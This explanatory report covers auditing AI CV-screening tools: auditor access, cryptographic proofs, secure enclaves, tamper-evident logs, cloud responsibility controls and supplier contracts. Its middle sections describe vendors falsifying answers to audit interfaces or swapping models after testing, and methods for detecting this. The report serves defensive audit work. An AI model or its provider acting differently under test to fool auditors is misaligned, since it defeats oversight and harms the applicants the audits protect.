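An auditor doesn't need model internals to answer most of these questions. Internals wouldn't help with the oversight questions, because a model's weights contain no information about, for example, whether a recruiter opened an application. An auditor can use outputs alone to check whether the product's controls work, but not to answer the other oversight questions.

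Documents are especially useful for finding the cause of a problem. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Its own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the design documents could have questioned the weighting years earlier. Similarly, an auditor who read that a software firm had trained its CV tool to copy past recruiters' choices would have reason to suspect bias, but would still have to test whether the tool had learned the recruiters' prejudices.

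For a CV tool, Casper and colleagues seem right that auditors need more than queries, but their case for documents and logs is stronger than their case for weights. The weights matter most when the auditor suspects manipulation or a bias that ordinary tests would miss. An auditor who can get only one kind of access beyond black-box queries should probably ask for the decision logs. They record what happened to real applicants, and a vendor can hand them over much more easily than another company's model.

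## How can an auditor know that the tested model is the one in use?

An audit of the CV tool can be accurate and still not apply to the software that ranks real applicants. The vendor might give the auditor answers from a fairer version than the one its customers use, a practice called audit manipulation. It might also pass an audit honestly and install a different model a month later.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal as proof that a company can program software to behave differently under test, and they see the same risk in AI.

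*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. Other mismatches between the system tested and the system in use may be accidental. For example, Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation. Both kinds of mismatch make an audit unreliable, so an auditor needs to be able to detect either.

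A few false answers can change an audit's verdict. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, altering two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor knows from another source how the tool really answers 50 of those cases, the chance that they include at least one of the two altered answers is only 23%.

### Asking through an ordinary account

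The simplest defence is to test the tool without telling the vendor. An auditor can open an ordinary customer account and send realistic applications at a normal pace, so the vendor has no obvious way to single them out. But many hiring tools are available only under a negotiated contract. The auditor could instead send invented applications through an employer's careers page, but this wastes recruiters' time and may produce only a rejection weeks later.

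Checking this is easier if the employer helps, because the employer is already an ordinary customer of the vendor. It can add test applications to its normal queue and compare the scores with those the vendor gave the auditor. To cheat, the vendor would then have to deceive its own customer in daily use. This doesn't protect against a dishonest employer, which controls both the queue and the records.

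Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues show in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that auditors who have only an interface the firm built for audits cannot detect false answers that bring the result within the permitted limit, however many queries they make. They propose comparing that interface with the one ordinary users see.

The two interfaces may give different results even if the firm is honest. The audit interface might have a field for gender, for example, while the ordinary one accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. The researchers' method is right for 94.2% of French names, so an honest firm would produce mismatches in about 5.8% of comparisons, or about 7 in 127. More than 12 mismatches would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so an auditor who finds 13 or more has good reason to suspect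 that the interfaces run different models.

The researchers simulated a firm whose real model had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women but whose audit interface passed the four-fifths rule. They report a 70% chance of detection when 127 of 750 queries were cross-checks. Their own formula gives a chance close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide. Using about 340 cross-checks raised the reported chance to 100% but made the estimate of the bias much less precise.

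The method assumes that the firm doesn't recognise the auditor on the ordinary interface. The auditor also has to estimate the normal mismatch rate from independent data, such as a census, because a firm that supplies the rate can pass off false answers as normal mismatches.

### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second interface can check whether the model's answers are wrong too often. A firm that falsifies answers to close a gap between groups will often make its model look less accurate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who collects cases with known correct answers, sets a limit on how many an unaltered model might get wrong, and flags any firm that exceeds it.

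The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because the researchers prove that a firm that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Public test data is therefore a poor choice, even when it is of high quality.

Secrecy gives the auditor only limited help. The researchers tested the method on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, and found that a firm could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled cases, the gap that a firm could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests, in which the model predicted whether the person in a photograph was smiling. That task is easy, so the auditor can expect an honest firm's model to make few errors and can set a strict limit on them.

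Judging who is suitable for a job is much harder, and the auditor of a CV tool would have to tolerate many apparent errors. In the researchers' mathematical model, the auditor also has no chance of catching a firm that equalises its answers if the correct answers show no gap between groups. This case matters for hiring. Suppose the women and men in the test are equally well qualified, but the real tool rejects more of the women. False answers that close the gap can also be closer to the correct ones, so the tool looks both fair and accurate to the auditor.

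### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues relax the need for secret test data by hiding which cases the auditor will use. The firm and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases. The firm answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic code, so it can't change them later. The auditor then collects the answers to a random selection through private information retrieval, which keeps the firm from learning which answers were collected.

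The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the firm's secrets. But a dishonest firm doesn't know which answers count, so it has to falsify answers throughout the pool. The auditor is therefore more likely to catch a false answer among the cases whose real answers it already knows.

The researchers calculated the chance of catching a firm that tries to hide half of its gap, using a pool twice the size of the audit and 50 known cases:

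| Data | Groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending predictions | Race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often roughly doubled, but doubling 1.5% gives only 3%. In the hate-speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool and the gap was less than one point, so a firm could hide half the gap with few false answers. An auditor of the CV tool would need a pool with many applicants from every group. The pool also has to resemble the tool's real applicants, because a firm could behave well on the agreed cases and badly elsewhere.

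### Auditors who pool their results

Twenty employers that use the same CV tool could learn more about it by pooling their audit results than any of them could alone. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to do this without sharing the underlying cases. Each auditor shares four numbers: how many people it tested from each of two groups and how many the model selected from each. The combined totals give the same gap in selection rates as a single audit of all the cases. Averaging the employers' separate gaps would not, because an employer with three female applicants would count as much as one with 3,000.

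One of the auditors might secretly work for the vendor and invent figures. Researchers simulated 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones, testing a language model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made a biased model pass as fair in 97% of audits.

The researchers' defence, called AUDITOPUS, makes auditors report in rounds and compares each auditor's new figures with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so its rates stay fairly steady. The simulated dishonest auditors had to keep adjusting theirs to cancel out the honest reports. If new figures differ from an auditor's past by *S* standard deviations, they count with a weight of

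1 ÷ (1 + *S*)²

A difference of three standard deviations reduces the weight to one sixteenth. With this defence, the dishonest auditors succeeded in 3% of audits. They succeeded in 24% and 41% under two standard methods that discount unusual results, partly because an honest employer with unusual applicants also looks suspicious.

AUDITOPUS is weakest when a model is only slightly over the limit. Nineteen dishonest auditors still succeeded in 20% of runs when the true gap was 6.3 points and the limit was 5. The researchers also assumed that the dishonest auditors did not coordinate, which seems optimistic if they all work for the same vendor.

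AUDITOPUS catches auditors who fabricate results, but it can't detect whether the vendor has swapped the model. Biswas and colleagues assume that the vendor answers auditors as it answers everyone else, because their queries look like ordinary traffic. That is plausible when the auditors are twenty real customers. But their combined figure describes the tool across all twenty, so it can hide a poor result at one employer, as New York's pooled audits showed.

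### Proving which model gave an answer

Statistical checks can show that two sets of answers probably came from different models. Cryptography can link an answer to a particular model while keeping the model secret. For the CV tool, this would take three steps:

1. The vendor commits to a model by publishing a short code calculated from its weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the vendor can't later claim that it belongs to a different model.
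2. The auditor supplies test applications, and the vendor runs the committed model on them. The vendor then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the model selected women and men at rates no more than 5 points apart.
3. When the tool scores a real applicant, the vendor proves that the score came from running the committed model on her application.

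To make such a proof, software rewrites the model's calculations as a long series of additions and multiplications. The auditor can then check, without repeating them or seeing the weights, that the vendor carried them out correctly. A vendor that used another model would have a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

A vendor that stops after the second step has proved something about a stored model, but not about the service its customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap".

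The third step used to be very slow. *FairProof* (2024) describes a system that proves the fairness of individual answers, and finds it practical for small neural networks on tabular data. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that the FairProof system makes a customer wait almost four minutes for an answer from a network with 130 parameters.

OATH postpones most of the proving. The customer and the vendor sign each question and answer, and the customer sends the auditor a code that reveals neither but would expose any later change to them. Later, the vendor proves that the gap between groups in the recorded answers is within the limit, and that the committed model produced a random sample of those answers. The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of customers. If a vendor used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching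 at least one, whether it had given ten thousand answers or ten million.

| Work | What the vendor proves | Parameters | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | The answer treats similar people alike | 130 | 236 seconds while the customer waits, plus 80 later |
| Franzese and colleagues | The gap is within the limit, and nearly all answers came from the committed model | 130 | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits, plus 0.006 later |
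| Franzese and colleagues | The same | 42.5 million | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits, plus 9.7 later |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | One answer came from the committed model | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | The same | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | The same | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds |

The later times for OATH are averages over all answers, including those that nobody checks individually. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured their times on a desktop-class Apple computer with 48 GB of memory. Their models with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters all took about the same time because the software padded the calculations to one fixed length, so these figures don't show how quickly the time would rise for larger models.

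Proving an answer takes far longer than producing it. The 110-parameter model gives an answer in about five millionths of a second, and proving that answer takes roughly 100,000 times as long. The delay may not matter in an investigation. If a regulator picked twenty rejected applicants and demanded proof of their scores, a vendor with a 3.5-million-parameter model could produce all the proofs in under three minutes.

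Language models are much larger. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a method that needs less computation, Priveri, which splits the calculation between several parties and hides test questions among the real ones. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it took 22.1 seconds to produce one token, which is roughly a short word. A bare score might need only a token or two, but an explanation of 200 tokens would take over an hour at that rate. Proofs already look practical for a bank's small credit-scoring model, but for a CV tool built on a language model they seem more suitable for occasional checks than for every applicant.

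The CV tool also has more than one owner. The software firm can't commit to weights it has never seen, so the model provider would have to commit to them and help produce the proofs. The commitment would also have to cover the software firm's instructions, ranking code and pass mark.

OATH would need further changes before a hiring vendor could use it. It assumes that each query includes the person's group, but CVs often omit sex or race. Its standard procedure also sets a separate pass mark for each group, which US law has banned for employment tests since 1991.

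### Running the audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor where the model can run almost normally, without most of the extra computation a proof requires. The hardware shields the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine ordinarily can't read or change what is running there. When a program starts, the hardware calculates a code that identifies the program.

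An auditor can then ask the hardware which program is running. The hardware returns an attestation, a signed statement that contains the fingerprint and a random number the auditor has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved program.

That fingerprint may not cover the model, because a program often loads the weights after it starts. The program therefore has to calculate a separate fingerprint of the weights and include it in what the hardware signs. An auditor who overlooks this could confirm that the right program is running but miss that it has loaded the wrong model.

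An audit of the CV tool could work as follows:

1. The vendor and the auditor agree on a testing program, and both inspect its code.
2. The program starts in an enclave, and each side checks the attestation before sending anything.
3. The vendor sends the model and the auditor sends the test applications, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the selection rates and the model's fingerprint, with a signature.
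5. Whenever the employer's system connects to the live tool, it requests an attestation and sends CVs only if the fingerprint matches the audited one.

The vendor never sees the test applications, so the auditor can keep them secret and reuse them in another audit. The model's weights also stay hidden from the auditor. The cloud company can pass on attestations as evidence without reading any CVs.

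Users of an enclave have to trust the chip's maker. Someone also has to inspect the test program, because an attestation is valid even if the test is badly written. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a flaw in the processor's built-in code could expose the model and let someone falsify the results. So could a side-channel attack, which extracts secrets from clues such as timing. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on the chip's security.

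Enclaves are much faster than proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite two image recognition systems that took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long in an enclave as with ordinary processing. The models were old and small, and early enclaves had only 90 to 256 MB of protected memory, which slowed at least one of them down. These figures therefore can't be used to predict how much an enclave would slow a large language model. Newer server processors largely remove the memory limit, and some of the graphics chips that run language models can also protect their memory and sign attestations. For a CV tool that scores thousands of applicants a week, an enclave seems more realistic than a proof for every score, if the employer is willing to trust the chip maker.

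### When the model changes after the audit

Commitments and attestations can both show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. In the system built by Scaramuzza and colleagues, any change to the committed files invalidates every earlier proof, even if the vendor has only recalibrated the model. This stops a vendor from presenting a new version as the audited one, but a vendor that updates its tool every week must either get a new audit each time or keep the audited version in service.

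The employer could require in its contract that every new version pass a fresh test before scoring real applicants. The tool would then stop automatically if its fingerprint changed. The rule would delay useful repairs as well as harmful changes, so the contract would need a fast route for urgent corrections.

An employer without any of this technology can rerun its stored set of applications at irregular intervals, not only when the vendor announces an update. It first has to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed, because a language model may not give the same answer twice. If 2 of 200 scores normally change between runs, and 30 change in a week with no reported update, the employer should ask why. If no scores change, the employer still can't rule out a change that affects only applications unlike those in the stored set.

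### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only the stated measure on the stated data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to models that pass on known test data but fail on new data. It proposes testing on data independent of the model and its training data. For the CV tool, the auditor should choose the test applications after the vendor has committed to the model, and replace any that the vendor has seen.

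Even fresh test data may not represent the people a model is used on. For example, a vendor could prove that its tool treats women and men equally among applicants for office jobs, and an employer could then use it to hire warehouse staff. OATH reduces this risk by also measuring the gap between groups among real customers, but it relies on their records being accurate.

A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen measure. A vendor could validly prove that its model has a perfect impact ratio under New York's median rule, but that rule ignores who is in the recruiter's top thirty.

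The proof may also leave out part of the tool. If the component that extracts text from CVs loses some applications, the vendor can still prove that the committed model scored every application it received. A smaller gap is that the proof usually applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to 0.1%, which could change the outcome for someone right at the pass mark.

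None of these methods can show that a recruiter paid attention. An attested log could prove how long the software displayed an application, but the employer would still need to plant errors to find out whether the recruiter was reading.

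## What can a provider show about customers' systems that it cannot inspect?

A cloud company can show where the CV tool runs and which of its staff had access to the machines, but it can't show that the tool treats women fairly. The model provider, the software firm and the employer hold the rest of the evidence. An auditor can combine this evidence only if the firms have agreed who keeps which records and the records use the same version numbers and applicant codes.

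### How cloud companies and customers divide the work

Cloud companies and their customers divide security tasks under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The dividing line depends on what the customer rents:

- With bare infrastructure, the host secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures everything it installs.
- With a platform, the host also maintains the operating system and tools such as databases.
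- With finished software, the host runs the program too, and the customer looks after its user accounts, settings and data.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) covers 207 security and privacy controls that hosts and customers can divide in this way.

The arrangement suits security because most tasks belong to one layer. The host locks the data centre, the customer manages its passwords, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Responsibility for bias is harder to divide. In the earlier example of a CV reader and a ranking component, the whole tool failed the four-fifths rule even though each part passed it. No firm would be responsible for that failure if each were responsible only for its own layer.

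### Who owns bias, explainability and supervision in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes cloud security standards, has extended shared responsibility to AI in its AI Controls Matrix. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 controls in 18 domains and a 320-question questionnaire for assessing firms.

The matrix has five roles. Four match the cloud company, the model provider, the software firm and the employer (the "AI customer" in the matrix). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) define the fifth as a firm that provides platforms for integrating and governing models in businesses. If the software firm rents its language model through such a platform, the chain gains another company.

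Several roles share responsibility for bias, explainability and human supervision. In the CV example, the alliance assigns all three to each of the four firms, but gives each firm different tasks.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend fairness tests on training and validation data, with measures such as demographic parity, and tracking the results across model updates. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell the employer to request its suppliers' fairness assessments and to commission outside audits for sensitive uses. For the software firm, the Alliance focuses on the user interface, for example whether a different display format affects some groups more than others. The firm's ranking code and pass mark are more likely sources of bias, but they fall only under a general instruction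 to all firms to assess disparate impact.

For explainability, the model provider publishes model cards, and the software firm shows users the main factors behind a result, such as through a "Why am I seeing this?" button. The employer decides how much explanation it needs before buying, then compares the vendor's claims with how the tool behaves in use. The cloud company provides tools for evaluating the models it hosts and documents their limits.

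For human supervision, the employer assigns and trains reviewers, and the alliance names hiring as one of the areas that need them. The software firm records every override with the reason for it and lets reviewers halt the system. A person at the model provider approves any model update that affects high-risk decisions such as hiring. The provider can only do this if it knows that someone is using its model to screen CVs, and it may not. It could find out from the customer, since the alliance also advises customers to tell providers about high-risk uses before those uses begin.

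Some of these tasks don't suit the firm that receives them. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to confirm that a cloud company can detect and log bias problems "in real-time usage" and that it isolates and encrypts its customers' data. A cloud company can do both only for AI services that it runs itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) includes a check on whether model development used fairness constraints, but an employer that rents a finished tool hasn't developed a model. The checks on human supervision have almost identical wording for cloud companies and employers, although only the employer has recruiters to supervise.

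A more useful control here requires the cloud company to record, for every control in the matrix, whether it owns that control, inherits it from a supplier or leaves it to the customer. The software firm should ask for that list. "Customer-owned" is an honest entry for bias in the firm's own software, and it means the firm should not expect any evidence from the cloud company.

The matrix also can't show whether a firm complies with the EU's AI Act. Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 controls fully match the Act, 112 partly match it and 85 have no match in it. These figures don't measure how many of the Act's duties the matrix covers, so a firm could implement all 247 controls and still be in breach.

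### Which evidence each firm can produce

| Control | Cloud company | Model provider | Software firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the system | Region, software version, access records, attestations | Model version and dates of changes | Versions of its instructions, ranking code and pass mark | Dates when it used each version |
| Bias | Record that testing and logging features were switched on | Results by group on general tasks | Paired tests of the finished tool | Selection rates by group |
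| Transparency | Storage locations, limits of its own AI services | Model card, known failures, permitted uses | Instructions for employers, tested reasons for scores | Notices to applicants, with dates |
| Human oversight | Access records for the log | Record of who approved a model update | Working override and pause buttons, log of their use | Override records and results of planted errors |

The cloud company's evidence is mostly about the first row. The alliance expects hosts to document for customers where they store data, which helps determine which country's privacy law applies. Access records can show that none of the host's staff opened the storage that holds the CVs. An attestation can show that the employer is using the version an auditor tested. A host knows the software versions on a platform it maintains, but on a bare server it may see only that the customer started a program.

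A host can also show that it offered a feature. AWS's *Responsible AI*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, describes a monitoring tool that alerts customers to inaccurate predictions, and "service cards" that list the intended uses and limits of AWS's own AI services. The CV tool's vendor could use such a monitor, but only if someone supplied the correct answers, which employers rarely have. A host's record that the monitor was available doesn't show that anyone switched it on, or that anyone read the alerts if it was on.

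General descriptions of testing are weaker still. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* says that its methods "may include" human evaluation, benchmarks and simulated use, and that its data sets range from thousands to trillions of data points. A software firm that rents a model from AWS can't tell from this how AWS tested that model, or on how many examples.

Test results from a model provider are more useful, but they don't cover the software firm's instructions, which could by themselves cause the tool to penalize career gaps. The software firm can test the finished tool, but usually on invented applications or CVs from other employers. Only the employer knows what happened to its own applicants. The alliance therefore wants auditors to confirm that AI customers don't rely solely on their providers' audits.

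### What two companies' terms require

Under AWS's published terms, decisions to hire or dismiss employees are "consequential decisions". A customer that uses AWS's AI services for such decisions must evaluate the risks and put human oversight, testing and other safeguards in place. It must also tell AWS, on request, how it intends to use the services and whether it complies with the policy. The customer and its users are responsible for the decisions.

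AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains Anthropic's terms for customers who rent its models through Amazon's platform. Customers must judge whether the model's outputs are suitable for their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". They must also warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, and answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. The terms incorporate Anthropic's separate usage policy, so customers have to read both documents.

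| Question | AWS's terms for its AI services | Anthropic's terms on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Is human oversight compulsory for hiring? | Yes, if "appropriate" to the use | The customer decides where review is appropriate, subject to the usage policy |
| Is testing compulsory? | Yes, but the clause sets no method or pass mark | The customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use |
| Can the company ask about the customer's use? | Yes | Yes |
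| Who answers for the result? | The customer and its users | The customer judges the outputs before using them |

AWS's wording is stricter on hiring because it mentions hiring explicitly and requires safeguards. But a software firm could meet the testing requirement, as worded, by checking only that the tool reads PDF files correctly. Neither company's clause mentions comparing results for women and men.

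Both companies reserve the right to ask questions but do not commit to asking them. An employer that hears "our model provider requires human oversight" therefore knows only that the contract requires it. To find out whether the oversight exists, the employer should ask the software firm what the firm last told the provider, and when.

### What a useful log entry contains

A log ties the different firms' evidence together. The AI Act will require automatic logs for hiring tools but doesn't list their contents. For the CV tool, one entry per application could contain these fields:

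| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; 14 May, 09:32 UTC | Reveals missing entries |
| Applicant code | A random code, with names stored elsewhere | Links the score to group data and to the final result |
| Job and stage | Data analyst, first screening | Keeps different jobs apart |
| Versions | Tool 4.2, exact model version, fingerprint of the instructions | Shows what produced the score |
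| Settings | Pass mark 65, top thirty shown | Makes it possible to repeat the decision |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file | Shows later whether a CV is the one scored |
| Reading errors | One date unreadable | Finds CVs that the software misread |
| Output | Score 52, rank 214 of 1,000, stated reason | Records what the tool decided |
| Display | Not in the top thirty; recruiter opened it at 11:05 | Shows whether a person could have intervened |
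| Human action | Restored, reason "date misread", reviewer 7 | Records the override |
| Final result | Interviewed | Shows whether the override was useful |
| Previous fingerprint | A code calculated from entry 48,212 | Reveals later changes |

The fingerprints are codes like those that identify a model in an enclave. The software firm should add a secret key when it calculates them, because otherwise someone who already has a copy of a person's CV could calculate its fingerprint and look it up in the log.

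The log should leave out applicants' sex, ethnicity and disability status. The employer can keep that information in a separate file under the same applicant codes and join it to the log only to calculate selection rates.

**Protection against alteration.** The last field links the entries in a chain. If *H* is the fingerprint calculation, each entry's fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

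If the software firm later changes the score in entry 500, that entry's fingerprint will no longer match the copy inside entry 501. The firm controls the log, so it could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint. To prevent this, it should send the newest fingerprint to the employer every day. A rewritten chain would then not match the fingerprints the employer already holds.

The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software wrote an entry for every applicant. The employer can check for missing entries by comparing the number of applications with the number of log entries. If its careers page received 1,000 applications and the log contains 940, then 60 applications were lost before scoring, perhaps because the software couldn't open the files.

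Legal minimums for keeping records range from six months under the AI Act to four years in California. Six months is too short to measure the gap in selection rates between men and women precisely. With 100 applicants of each sex a month, the margin of error would still be about 5.7 percentage points.

EU data protection law, by contrast, bars firms from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A coded record is still personal data if the employer can match the code to a name. The best solution is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The employer can delete CVs and full prompts once the time for appeals and claims has passed, unless a law such as California's requires it to keep applications. It can keep scores, versions and overrides for as long as the longest rule requires, and monthly totals indefinitely. Deleting a CV does not break the chain, because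 the chain contains only the CV's fingerprint.

Some business customers want a model provider to promise not to store their prompts or the model's answers. Software firms that handle CVs value this promise because the CVs contain personal information. But if an applicant later disputes a score, a provider that kept the promise can't confirm what its model answered. It also can't follow the alliance's advice to log and review interactions that may break its rules.

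A signed receipt would resolve much of this conflict. With each answer, the model provider would return the model's version, the time, and fingerprints of the prompt and the answer, all under its digital signature. The software firm would store the receipt, and the provider would store nothing. If the firm later produced a prompt and an answer that matched the receipt, an auditor would know that the provider's model had given that answer. Receipts wouldn't help the provider detect misuse, but it could scan prompts as they arrive and keep only suspicious ones. It would have to describe this exception in its promise.

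### How contracts carry duties along the chain

The employer usually has no contract with the model provider, so it can make demands only of the software firm, which then has to get what it needs from its own suppliers. The software firm's promise to the employer is therefore worth little unless those suppliers have made a matching one.

The AI Act supports some of these demands. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those firms to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the permitted uses, the model's design and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results for women and men. Methods for detecting bias in the training data are listed in Annex XI, which covers the file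 that the model provider keeps for regulators. The software firm has no automatic right to see that file.

Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The software firm can download such a model and test it directly, so the exemption is less of a problem for the firm than it may seem.

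Article 25 goes further for hiring tools. From December 2027, it will require a written agreement between the software firm and its suppliers, which gives the firm a chance to ask for results by group. But a small vendor has little bargaining power with a large model provider and may have to accept standard terms. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which small vendors could cite when negotiating.

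The alliance lists subjects that every service agreement should cover, including changes, logging, incidents, privacy and the right to audit. Four kinds of clause matter most for the CV tool.

The employer needs the right to test the tool with its own job applications and to have an outside auditor do the same. The software firm needs its model provider's permission for this, because an auditor who sends thousands of unusual CVs may otherwise break the provider's rules. A large cloud company is unlikely to let every customer inspect its data centres. It will usually offer an outside auditor's report instead, which may not cover bias.

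**Notice of model changes.** Suppose the software firm promises employers 30 days' notice of any new language model, but its supplier promises the firm only 14. The firm can't keep its promise unless the old model stays available until the 30 days are up. Its contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee a period when both versions run, so that the firm and the employer can test both on the same stored applications. The alliance suggests that auditors ask customers whether they review model updates and whether they can return to an earlier version.

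A model provider's acceptable use policy can ban customers from using the model in hiring, or allow it on conditions. A clear ban on high-risk uses can release the provider from the duty to help under the amended Article 25. AWS's wording allows use in hiring with safeguards, so a provider with similar wording probably couldn't claim that release.

Cloud customers usually want the host to delete their data when they leave, and the alliance recommends agreeing on deletion in advance. But if the employer changes vendors in June, an applicant rejected in May may still complain in September. The employer should receive a complete copy of the log before anyone deletes it.

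### The CV tool from server to recruiter

In an invented example, the tool passes 50% of men and 47% of women to the recruiter in April, an impact ratio of 0.94. From mid-May, the rate for men stays the same but the rate for women falls to 38%, which lowers the ratio to 0.76. With 300 female applicants in each period, the 9-point drop has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

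The employer can state that fewer women reached the recruiter after mid-May, but it can't tell why. The jobs, the applicants or the tool might have changed. The employer checks each type of job separately and finds the same drop, so it asks the software firm.

The software firm can show that it changed neither its instructions nor its pass mark. The cloud company's records support this, as they show that the same program ran on the same servers throughout and that nobody replaced any files. The cloud company may claim only that its own part of the system was stable, not the whole tool, because the language model runs on another company's machines.

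The log entries show that the model's version number changed on 12 May. The model provider confirms that it released an update that day and supplies its test results, in which the new version treated male and female names alike. Those results may be accurate, but the provider did not test for career gaps, which turn out to be the problem.

The old version of the model is still available, so the software firm runs 400 stored pairs of applications through both versions. The applications in each pair differ only in that one has a career gap. With the old model, the application with the gap fails and the other passes in 10 pairs. With the new model, this happens in 130 pairs. The reverse never happens with either model. A gap therefore lowers the pass rate by 32.5 percentage points, up from 2.5. If 30% of the employer's female applicants have a gap, the extra 30 points would lower women's overall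 selection rate by 0.30 × 30 = 9 points, the same as the drop the employer saw.

No firm could have reached that conclusion alone. The employer had the outcomes but no test of the model. The software firm had the test but didn't know the applicants' sex, and the model provider had the date of the change. The cloud company contributed the least, although its records ruled out one explanation.

Each firm can now make a narrow claim:

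- The cloud company can say that the software firm's program didn't change and that none of its own staff opened the data.
- The model provider can say that it changed the model on 12 May and found no difference between male and female names.
- The software firm can say that the new model penalises career gaps far more heavily when used with its instructions.
- The employer can say that women's selection rate fell, and can list the applicants it should now review.

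"Our AI is fair" would go beyond the evidence for all four of them.

Even complete records leave some questions unanswered. Nobody knows why the new model gives lower ratings to applicants with career gaps. The model provider could examine the model's internals, but it would need the software firm's instructions and realistic CVs to reproduce the problem, and its contract may not oblige it to look. The employer doesn't know the sex of applicants who left that question blank. Recruiters might have raised the alarm sooner if they had noticed strong candidates with career gaps among the rejected, but the log can show only that they didn't open those applications.

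The result also depends on details that are easy to neglect. If the log had recorded the model's marketing name instead of its exact version, the entries before and after 12 May would have looked the same. If the provider had withdrawn the old version immediately, the software firm could not have compared the two versions.

### Should infrastructure firms police their customers?

A cloud company that learns of the biased CV tool could suspend the software firm's account. People disagree about whether cloud companies should look for such cases, or should serve any lawful customer and leave oversight to regulators.

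Supporters of policing point out that a few large companies host many AI systems, so a rule they enforce would reach vendors that a regulator has never heard of. Hosts also earn money from these systems, and they aren't neutral now, since the alliance expects them to ban activities such as spam and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, monitor for violations and state when they will suspend a customer. On this view, a company that cuts off spammers can hardly call it improper to act against illegal discrimination.

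The comparison with spam is imperfect because a host can detect spam and cryptocurrency mining from traffic and processor use, without reading a customer's files. It can't detect a biased hiring tool this way, since a tool that marks down career gaps uses the same computing power as one that doesn't. To find the bias, the host would have to read CVs and scores and learn the applicants' sex, which would take away the privacy its customers pay for.

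Scanning would also wrongly flag many customers. Suppose 10,000 customers each run a hiring tool and 500 of the tools are seriously biased. A scan that catches 80% of the biased tools and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 400 biased tools and 950 acceptable ones. About 70% of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Suspending a customer's account can also shut down its other systems, such as its website or payroll.

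Supporters of neutrality add that hosts have no special expertise in discrimination law and may sell AI products that compete with their customers'. They argue that letting hosts decide which lawful businesses may operate could do more harm than a biased tool. Lawmakers have partly accepted this argument. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what their customers store, and Colorado's new law exempts web hosting and data storage.

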